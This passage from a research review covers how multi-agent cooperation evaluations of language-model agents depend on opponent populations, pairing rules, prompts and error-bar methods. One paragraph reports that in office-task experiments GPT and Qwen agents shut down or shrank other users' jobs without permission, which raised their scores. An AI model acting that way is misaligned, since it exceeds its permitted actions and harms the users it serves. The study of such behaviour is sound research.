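Chance is another possible cause. When several agents are almost level, the one on top has probably had some luck that may not recur in the next round. Smith and colleagues warn that Elo can be unstable when differences are small. Running the six finalists again with the organisers' bots would have shown how much the order changes when the opponents stay the same. When Smith and colleagues combined the results of both stages, taehun_cgcal was still first, with a rating of 1546, and in2ai_megamind was fifth, with 1475, ahead of the baseline.

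### How well the agents did overall

The rankings don't show how low the scores were. Smith and colleagues rescaled each scenario so that 0 was the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, and the average agent scored 0.43. Fifteen agents had a higher Elo rating than the baseline, but only five were clearly better than it in a statistical model that accounted for differences between scenarios.

Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios with labels such as persuasion. The persuasion label applied to every substrate except Haggling, so its effect is hard to separate from other differences between Haggling and the rest. In the Measurement Layouts, the lowest-scoring agents were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

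Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public development scenarios than in the final evaluation. They could submit an agent every day for two months and watch the leaderboard, and together they made 878 attempts. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents were fitted too closely to the public scenarios. This is likely, but contestants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which could explain some of the gap.

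## How results change with pairing and population

In the Concordia contest, new opponents were only one possible reason for the leader's fall. Other researchers have deliberately varied which agents meet. The effects are often large, but in most of these studies the researchers also changed something else, such as what the agents knew about one another.

### The same matches in a different population

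CoopEval gives the cleanest comparison because Tewolde and colleagues calculated scores for two populations from the same matches. The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on low reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, the trust game and a three-player public goods game, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

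The models played each game once in its plain form and again under rules that can make cooperation worthwhile. Under one rule, the same players met repeatedly and saw the last three rounds. Another rule let players hand their move to a mediator, a program with a published plan. The mediator could, for example, cooperate only if everyone had handed over their move. A third rule let players sign contracts that shifted points between them depending on their moves. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

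In practice, the six models wouldn't stay equally common, because users would tend to abandon those that do badly. Tewolde and colleagues modelled this with replicator dynamics, a calculation in which better-scoring agents take a growing share of the population. Each model starts with a sixth of the population, and its share then changes step by step:

new xᵢ = xᵢ e^(η fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(η fⱼ)

Here xᵢ is model i's share, fᵢ is its average payoff against the current mixture, and η sets the speed of change. Tewolde and colleagues used η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps.

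The three programs from the ten-round example show how this works. At the start, always-defect averages 2.47 points per round, tit for tat 2.30 and always-cooperate 2.00. After one step, their shares of the population are 34.0%, 33.5% and 32.5%. Always-defect grows to just under 40% after about 16 steps, then shrinks because always-cooperate, its main source of points, has become scarce. In the end, tit for tat has about 84% of the population, always-cooperate has the rest, and always-defect has almost vanished. The outcome depends on the starting mixture. In a population of only tit for tat and always-defect, tit for tat dies out if it starts with less than one seventeenth of the population.

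The table gives CoopEval's average payoffs over the four games, on the scale where 0 is mutual defection and 1 is mutual cooperation:

| Rule | Six models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The second column reuses the same matches with new weights. The models' behavior, prompts, information and games are the same in both columns, so the population accounts for the whole difference. Under repeated play, the six models would average 0.79 if each faced the final population. About half of the rise from 0.59 to 0.99 therefore comes from better opponents, and the other half from excluding the models that died out from the average.

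In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but it fell to second-lowest as the models' shares of the population shifted. Its own share eventually shrank, as did those of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues describe Qwen3-30B as an occasional defector under contracts, so it probably did well early on for the same reason as always-defect in the example.

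The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024 and the other models from 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how much a population can affect results than of how today's models would rank.

### Changing partners every round

CoopEval also includes an experiment in which each model got a random new partner every round, along with that partner's record. The average payoff was 0.32 when the record covered the partner's own recent rounds, and 0.23 when it also covered the earlier rounds of players the partner had met. With fixed partners, the average was 0.59.

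The pairing rule may not explain the whole drop, because the information available to the agents also changed. With a fixed partner, an agent sees how that partner has treated it, but with changing partners it sees how a stranger has treated others and has to judge whether a defection was greed or a fair response. The two variants with changing partners differ only in how much history they show, and the average was 0.09 lower with the longer history. That is about a third of the 0.27 drop from fixed partners to the shorter history, although each of these averages has a margin of error of at least 0.10.

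Further tests in the prisoner's dilemma also suggest that the models have trouble handling information. With changing partners, they cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, even though this should have given them less reason to cooperate. Neither change made much difference with a fixed partner.

The ranking of the six models nearly reversed between fixed and changing partners, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest average with fixed partners (0.65) and the lowest with changing partners (0.20 with the shorter record), while Qwen3-30B went from second-lowest to highest. Chance may account for some of this, because Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run every line-up with changing partners, and each model's score depended partly on the order in which it met the others.

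### Populations of strategies written by language models

CoopEval's replicator dynamics treats the population as infinitely large, so luck does not affect which models survive. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated small populations, where luck does have an effect. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned these into programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles.

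A population had twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, an agent drew a strategy at random from those written for its attitude. The population then changed by a Moran process:

1. Every agent plays every other agent for 1,000 rounds.
2. The program picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
3. The copy replaces an agent chosen at random.
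4. The process repeats until all twelve agents have the same attitude.

If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over a population would equal its starting share. Willis and colleagues started some populations with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. By chance alone, 33% of the first kind and 67% of the second would become entirely aggressive.

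The payoffs for GPT-4o's strategies under the plainest prompt show why the starting mixture matters. The last two columns are averages over an agent's eleven opponents:

| Points per round for | vs aggressive | vs cooperative | vs neutral | Four of each | Eight aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.47 | 1.94 |
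| Neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.47 | 1.94 |

With four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents earned much less than the others, and only 14% of the runs ended with every agent aggressive. With eight aggressive agents, the three attitudes earned the same, and 66% of the runs ended with every agent aggressive, almost exactly what chance predicts. The strategies, prompt and game were the same in both cases, so the difference is due to the opponents.

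Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the share of runs that ended all aggressive under the plainest prompt. "Noise" means each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Strategies written by | Four of each | Eight aggressive | Four of each, noise | Eight aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
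| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 15% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 20% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 14% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

Without noise, aggressive strategies did worse than chance for all four newer models, under all three prompts and from both starting mixtures. Zúñiga Bolívar calls this a persistent cooperative bias and notes that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The low share of aggressive outcomes is much better evidence of that bias than the count of ten, which means little because cooperative and neutral strategies usually behaved almost identically.

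Noise made aggressive outcomes more common in all twelve combinations when the attitudes started equal. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise gives cover to aggression, since a victim can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. In populations that started with eight aggressive agents, noise pushed three of the twelve combinations above the 67% expected by chance. (Zúñiga Bolívar's text counts two, but the table of results has a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 70%.)

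Changing the prompt can affect results as much as changing the population. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the share of all-aggressive outcomes from the aggressive start rose from 12% to 59%. Changing the starting mixture under the plain prompt had moved that share by only ten percentage points. Rewriting made the aggressive strategies more willing to cooperate, so they earned more and survived more often. A population that ends all aggressive can therefore be fairly cooperative. Two of Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies averaged 2.43 points per round against each other, compared with 1.00 for two of the originals.

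Comparisons between models are less reliable. In the original study, GPT-4o turned every strategy into code, while in the extension each company's model coded its own, so a difference between models may partly reflect how their strategies were coded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, while Zúñiga Bolívar's four models came out in 2025 and 2026, and two of those four are small, inexpensive versions.

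Each population also contained strategies from only one model. A high share of aggressive outcomes for Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore shows only how its aggressive strategies fare against its own cooperative ones, and they might fare differently against Claude's. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) has the same limitation and acknowledges that mixed populations are far more likely in practice. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, mixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with classic strategies such as tit for tat. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, which was disastrous for their scores, while Google's exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors.

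### Groups of four and groups of 64

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one opponent at a time. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved to games in which a whole group shares the outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies under instructions to be either selfish or collective-minded. The strategies saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't target individual players.

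The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' agents played in groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible gap raises the chance of copying only from 50% to 73%. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

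| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk (a disaster strikes unless half contribute) | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the gap to chance in how groups are formed. If half the users are collective-minded, on average one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of them, and other users will imitate them because of their high payoffs. A group of 64 has almost no chance of being entirely collective-minded.

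The incentives also changed, at least in the public goods game. Each player can keep 1 point or contribute it, which gives the group 2 points to divide equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.5 points, a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back about 0.03 points, a net loss of about 0.97. The fall in welfare from 65% to 4% therefore reflects both a change in who meets whom and a change in the game's incentives. Keeping the net loss from contributing constant as the group grew would have separated the two.

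A simpler test in the same study kept the group size fixed and varied only the share of collective strategies. Each group's strategies all came from one model. In the public goods game, welfare for Claude's and GPT's strategies collapsed when that share fell to around 40%. Gemini's strategies did reasonably well even in all-selfish groups, because its selfish strategies cooperated fairly often until the last round. An evaluator who tested only all-collective groups would have missed this difference. All three models are small versions from 2025 and 2026, run with little reasoning to save money, so stronger models might write quite different strategies.

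### Random partners and chosen partners

Agents that learn from scratch make it easier to test the pairing rule, since they bring no habits from earlier training. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained small neural networks to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent tried only to maximise its own payoff and could see an opponent's last move. When paired at random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped.

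In the other version, each agent chose its partner for the round, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. Cooperation then developed in stages:

1. The agents hadn't yet learned to choose well, so nearly all of them defected.
2. They learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them.
3. The victims learned to defect against anyone who had just defected, and exploitation stopped paying.
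4. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents were playing something close to tit for tat, and most encounters were cooperative.

Both versions used the same game and learning method, but agents that choose partners first get to compare everyone's last move, so they also have more information. Cooperative agents are chosen more often and play more matches, so an average over all matches gives them more weight than a round robin would.

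Random pairing doesn't always lead to defection. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 learning agents on a network and drew each agent's opponents at random from its neighbours. They generated 100 networks of each of three types, and in two of the types, agents with more neighbours tended to learn to defect. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same kind of opponent several times in a row, so it has less chance to learn the benefit of cooperating with a retaliator.

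The third type keeps the average number of neighbours at four and varies only how many steps separate two agents. Fewer than 60% of encounters ended in mutual defection when the average distance was above 3.5 steps, but the share could exceed 90% when the distance was below 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when agents are close together. The game, the learning method and the information stayed the same, so both findings concern the pairing alone. An evaluator who lets every agent meet every other is using the densest possible network, which was the least favourable to cooperation here.

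### What an agent knows about its opponent

Son and colleagues also let agents choose partners, and varied what the agents could see. When agents saw only the opponent's last move, cooperation spread as it had in 2019. When the researchers added a number identifying the opponent, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of encounters. A defector could now learn to exploit one particular victim, while a cooperative agent, which many others chose, had to learn a separate response to each exploiter. Showing the last five or ten moves brought mutual cooperation back above 50%. The pairing rule stayed the same throughout, so these changes came from the information agents were given. The agents are tiny networks trained only on this game, and a language model might use a name or number differently.

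In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to choose a move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and varied only this score. In the main experiment, the score was just a number in the prompt and wasn't based on any real opponent.

Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random with or without a score.

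Cooperating can make sense here even for a selfish player. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the score X is the chance that the opponent makes the same choice as the player. If the opponent defects the rest of the time, cooperating earns 2X on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when X is above 50%. If the opponent does the opposite of the player the rest of the time, defecting earns 3 − 2X on average, so cooperating is better when X is above 75%. Some models reasoned in roughly this way. Others, such as GPT-5.4 mini, assumed their choice couldn't affect the opponent's move, which makes defecting always better. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right, so a low cooperation rate in this test is not a sign of poor reasoning.

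But some of the cooperation had little to do with the similarity score itself. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score but said it was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity. When Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from the models' answers to other benchmarks, the choice of benchmark made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were pure noise.

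An evaluator can thus move a cooperation rate from 0% to 100% by changing one sentence about the opponent, without changing how the opponent plays. A test that tells models they are playing a copy of themselves measures their response to that sentence as well as to the copy. This evidence is fairly recent, since five of the nine models date from 2026, three from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

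In most of these experiments, the agents play abstract games. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents office tasks in which several users need the same limited resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages. The table gives results for three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome:

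| Setting | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share the machines that test their code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients need a place in a full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

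The coordinator has no other agents to deal with and sees every user's request at once. The clinic scenarios help to separate these two advantages, because in half of them each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over several calls. When the facts were scattered, GPT-5.6-sol's team succeeded in 57% of cases and its coordinator in 93%. When they came in one call, the team succeeded in 93% and the coordinator in 97%, so most of that model's gap came from difficulty combining information. Opus 5's team was 12 to 14 percentage points behind its coordinator in both halves. In most of the cases the team failed, its agents had looked for a later date instead of moving a routine appointment.

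When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the clinic to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts from other callers and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's score rose from 71% to 95%. The coordinator scored 84%, but without the extra instructions. A large part of the team's original low score was therefore due to the prompt rather than to any unwillingness to cooperate.

The way the software delivered messages also affected the results. In the personal assistant setting, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 episodes, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

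Larger teams did worse in the computing-budget setting, partly because many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so the number of agents may not be the only cause. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the score at every size. In teams of four and eight, a lead that ranked jobs by value did better than the coordinator.

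Episodes in which agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, because the score counts only the value of the finished work. GPT and Qwen agents did this four to seven times per episode, Sonnet 5 agents did it about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 agents never did. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so an Opus 5 agent never had to share a budget with agents that shut down its jobs. Among the other language-model studies here, only OpenSocialJax included newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol.

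## Error bars and reproducibility

The error bar on a score in a multi-agent evaluation usually covers only chance variation in matches against the same opponents, though readers tend to take it as the range in which a repeat of the test would fall.

### Why the usual error bar is too small

The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of results. This assumes that the results are independent, but matches that share an opponent aren't, because scores tend to be high in all the matches against an opponent that is easy to cooperate with. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same problem in question-and-answer tests. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was 0.44 when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

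Suppose a focal agent plays four opponents in three scenarios, with 25 episodes of each combination. The table gives its average scores out of 100. Scores within each combination have a standard deviation of 15 across episodes.

| Opponent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 70 | 64 | 70 |
| B | 64 | 58 | 52 | 58 |
| C | 52 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| D | 32 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
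| Mean | 56 | 50 | 44 | 50 |

The 300 results have a standard deviation of about 22.6, so the usual standard error is 22.6/√300 = 1.3. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, runs from 47.4 to 52.6. Playing four times as many episodes would halve the interval's width, but the extra 900 episodes would not measure how the agent does against a fifth opponent.

To allow for new opponents and scenarios, the evaluator has to separate the three sources of variation:

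SE² = σ²(opponents) / O + σ²(scenarios) / S + σ²(episodes) / (O × S × K)

O is the number of opponents, S is the number of scenarios, and K is the number of episodes for each combination. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives a general version for tables with missing combinations.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Number | Contribution to SE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 18.8 | 4 | 88 |
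| Scenarios | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Episodes | 15 | 300 | 0.75 |

The standard error is therefore about 10, not 1.3, and nearly 90% of SE² comes from having only four opponents. With 16 equally varied opponents and six episodes of each combination, the standard error would fall to 5.9, although the total number of episodes would be slightly lower. (Real results usually need a fourth term, because some opponents are difficult only in certain scenarios.)

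### Resampling whole opponents

Many evaluators calculate intervals with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of results at random from the ones they have, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval.

The width of the interval depends on whether they draw episodes or opponents. If they draw single episodes, each new set contains about 75 from each opponent, and the interval is again about 47 to 53. If they draw whole opponents, with all their episodes, one set might be A, A, C and D, with a mean of 53, and another B, D, D and D, with a mean of 34. There are 256 equally likely draws, and the interval runs from 34 to 64, about six times as wide. Even that is too narrow with so few opponents, and the standard correction for small samples (the t distribution) gives 20 to 80.

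Evaluators can resample scenarios at the same time by drawing rows and columns of the table separately. Owen shows that this makes the interval slightly too wide and cites a proof that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such tables.

Published intervals often keep the opponents or games fixed. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a leaderboard for game-playing language models, resamples matches within each pair of models. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) resamples whole three-player matches but keeps its ten board games fixed. These intervals help assess whether the same models would rank the same way if they played the same games again, but not whether the ranking would hold with new opponents or games.

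The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction for question benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), where a score on a fixed set of questions needs a different interval from a score over all similar questions. In the example, if the score is meant to cover only the four opponents and three scenarios, the only uncertainty comes from random variation within episodes. The interval is then 48.3 to 51.7, and the usual error bar is slightly too wide.

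The wider interval treats the opponents as a random sample of those the agent might meet, but organisers choose bots deliberately and contestants volunteer. Like Axelrod's reweighted tournaments, it can't account for a kind of opponent that nobody included.

### Comparing agents against the same opponents

Two agents can be clearly compared even when the interval around each score is wide. Suppose a second agent averages 75, 61, 52 and 32 against A, B, C and D. It scores 5, 3, 6 and 6 points more than the first agent, an average of 5. These differences vary so little that the 95% interval for the average difference is 2.7 to 7.3, even with only four opponents. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models generally.

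Testing two agents against the same opponents reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores much less when the agents do well against different opponents, as often happens in social dilemmas. In the ten-round example with three programs, always-defect outscores tit for tat by 20 points against always-cooperate and by 1 point against always-defect, but scores 16 points fewer against tit for tat. The average difference is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 10.4. Playing more matches among those three programs would not show which is better in general.

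Evaluations of language models may need many repeats, even against fixed opponents. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-weight models against one another in five one-round games. The share of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off only after about 150 repeats, compared with about five in ordinary question-and-answer tests. For reinforcement learning, *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 training runs per algorithm and environment.

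When He and colleagues recomputed SocialGym's overall ranking of ten models from a random fifth of the episodes, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. Rating each model separately against stronger, similar and weaker opponents changed its rating by only 8 Elo points on average. These results are good evidence that the ranking is stable among those ten models, but they don't show how adding another model would affect it. The order of closely ranked models is also less certain than the overall ranking. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't support naming a winner.

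### The interquartile mean

ZSC-Eval uses the interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This average has become common in reinforcement learning, where a few training runs often go badly wrong.

The results that an interquartile mean drops may be the ones that matter most in a test of cooperation. Suppose one agent scores 60 with each of eight opponents, while another scores 0 with two of them, 60 with four and 65 with two. Both have an interquartile mean of 60, but their ordinary means are 60 and about 46. The second agent may be easy to exploit, or it may start fights that it loses, and the interquartile mean doesn't show either problem.

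The result also depends on which episodes the evaluator trims. Dropping the lowest-scoring quarter of episodes can remove an entire difficult scenario if all its scores are low. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* reports that when the organisers trimmed episodes, the teams' scores moved much closer together but their order held, so much of the gap between teams came from their best and worst episodes. Reporting the ordinary mean and the worst opponent's result alongside the interquartile mean would show the effect of trimming.

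### What has to stay the same

Repeating a result exactly requires the opponents' code or weights. If an opponent is a language model, it requires the exact version, because even models from the same family can behave very differently. In Mammadli and colleagues' game of chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 did not give way in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always gave way.

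The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also has to match. Some evaluators set it to zero to reduce noise, but Miller advises against this because it can change the behaviour under test. A model that gives the one-word answer "cooperate" 60% of the time at the normal setting would give it every time at zero. Reusing the random seed may not reproduce a model's answers if the model runs on its provider's computers.

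The match schedule includes who plays whom, how often and in which seat. *Age of LLM* (2026) ranks models in a two-player strategy game after 54 matches, with 3 to 15 per model. The models faced different mixes of opponents and didn't swap sides. The paper calls the ranking preliminary and recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with sides swapped.

Evaluators also need a rule for invalid answers. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions, of which 60 are cooperative, 20 are defections and 20 are unreadable. Its cooperation rate is 75% if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable answers, 60% if they count as defections, and 70% if the software replaces them with random moves. *RSD-Poker* (2026), on poker-playing programs, keeps every illegal attempt in the total and records retries even when the final attempt succeeds.

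### How much the prompt matters

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had copies of four models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They gave each player the same strategic character in three formats, such as plain text or a table. They also varied the framing of the game and the format of the record of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points:

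| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain character and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The differences are statistically significant for all four models in the first row, but only for GPT-5.2 in the last row. Picking the largest of several differences also somewhat exaggerates its size.

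The size of the effect depended on the opponent. The same change of character moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents and by 75 points against a copy of itself. One likely reason is that both copies received the new description and then reacted to each other. DeepSeek's rate moved less against a copy than against the scripts, so results from testing prompt wording against one set of opponents may not hold for another.

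Cooperation scores can also change when the incentives stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same constant, which in theory should make no difference. Cooperation changed substantially in five commercial models, often in opposite directions, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt.

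Other rewordings have had little effect. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tried three paraphrases of each of two prompts on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the scores moved by about 2 percentage points on average. When *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B remained highly cooperative and o1-mini remained much less so, but the new wording was run only once. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models cooperated more than people did, and replacing the usual action names with "blue" and "yellow" didn't remove the difference.

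Simple paraphrases may therefore be fairly safe, but changing a character description or the payoff numbers is riskier. The evidence that paraphrases are safe comes from few prompts and mostly older models, so evaluators still need to test several wordings and report how much the scores vary.

### When the model changes

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games with randomised action labels. Cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's small models to the next and rose in Google's:

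| OpenAI model | Cooperation rate | Google model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

GPT-5.4, which is larger and later, cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the fall isn't a steady trend across OpenAI's models. The number of cooperation trials per model ranged from 56 to 616, and the models may not all have met the same mix of opponents. Even so, a result for one generation is poor evidence about the next.

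Providers can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A dated version name is supposed to identify a model that doesn't change. However, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect in one dated version of GPT-4o that was present in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight repeats in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update, but a fault in the researchers' own software could also produce eight exact zeros. Although this case didn't involve a cooperation test, it is a good reason to record the dates of the runs and to rerun a few old matches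 before adding new ones.

### Reporting standards

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had similar problems earlier. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. They also reanalysed a comparison of two learning algorithms, QMIX and VDN, on maps from the combat game StarCraft. QMIX did better across the full set of 14 maps, but there was no difference between the two on a plausible selection of six.

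Gorsane and colleagues ask researchers to use ten training runs and 320 final test episodes, report the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals, and publish their code and raw data. The bootstrap resamples training runs but keeps the maps fixed, so its intervals wouldn't have shown how much the results depended on the choice of six maps. Gorsane and colleagues instead ask the designers of each game to prescribe the maps. They wrote the protocol for games with one shared reward, so it doesn't cover how payoffs are divided in mixed-motive games.

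Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, checked 29 papers from April to December 2022. These papers were no more likely than earlier ones to give a measure of spread, and the share that stated the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63%. Many of them probably predate the protocol, published in September 2022, so this is a weak test of whether researchers adopted it.

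Recent work on language models follows such standards only in part. Mammadli and colleagues give 95% intervals from 300 repeats for their matches between fixed models, but they ran their model-selection methods with a single seed. Tewolde and colleagues published their code and played every line-up, but only three times each. General guidance for language-model tests is new. In early 2026, NIST published a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers agents as well as models. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agent evaluations from the scope of its 2026 best-practice document but noted that many of the practices apply to them.

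### Public and hidden opponents

Publishing the opponents lets anyone repeat a test, but it also lets entrants tune their agents to those opponents. Hiding the opponents prevents this tuning but makes the result impossible to check. Smith and colleagues hid the final scenarios of the Concordia contest so that entrants would have to design for situations they knew nothing about. NIST has adopted the same approach for a programme that tests models on data their developers can't access, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

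Organisers can get most of the benefits of both hidden and public opponents by keeping the opponents secret during a contest and publishing them afterwards, as the Melting Pot organisers promised to do. The next contest needs new opponents, and its scores won't be comparable with the old ones unless the organisers also run some earlier agents against the new opponents.

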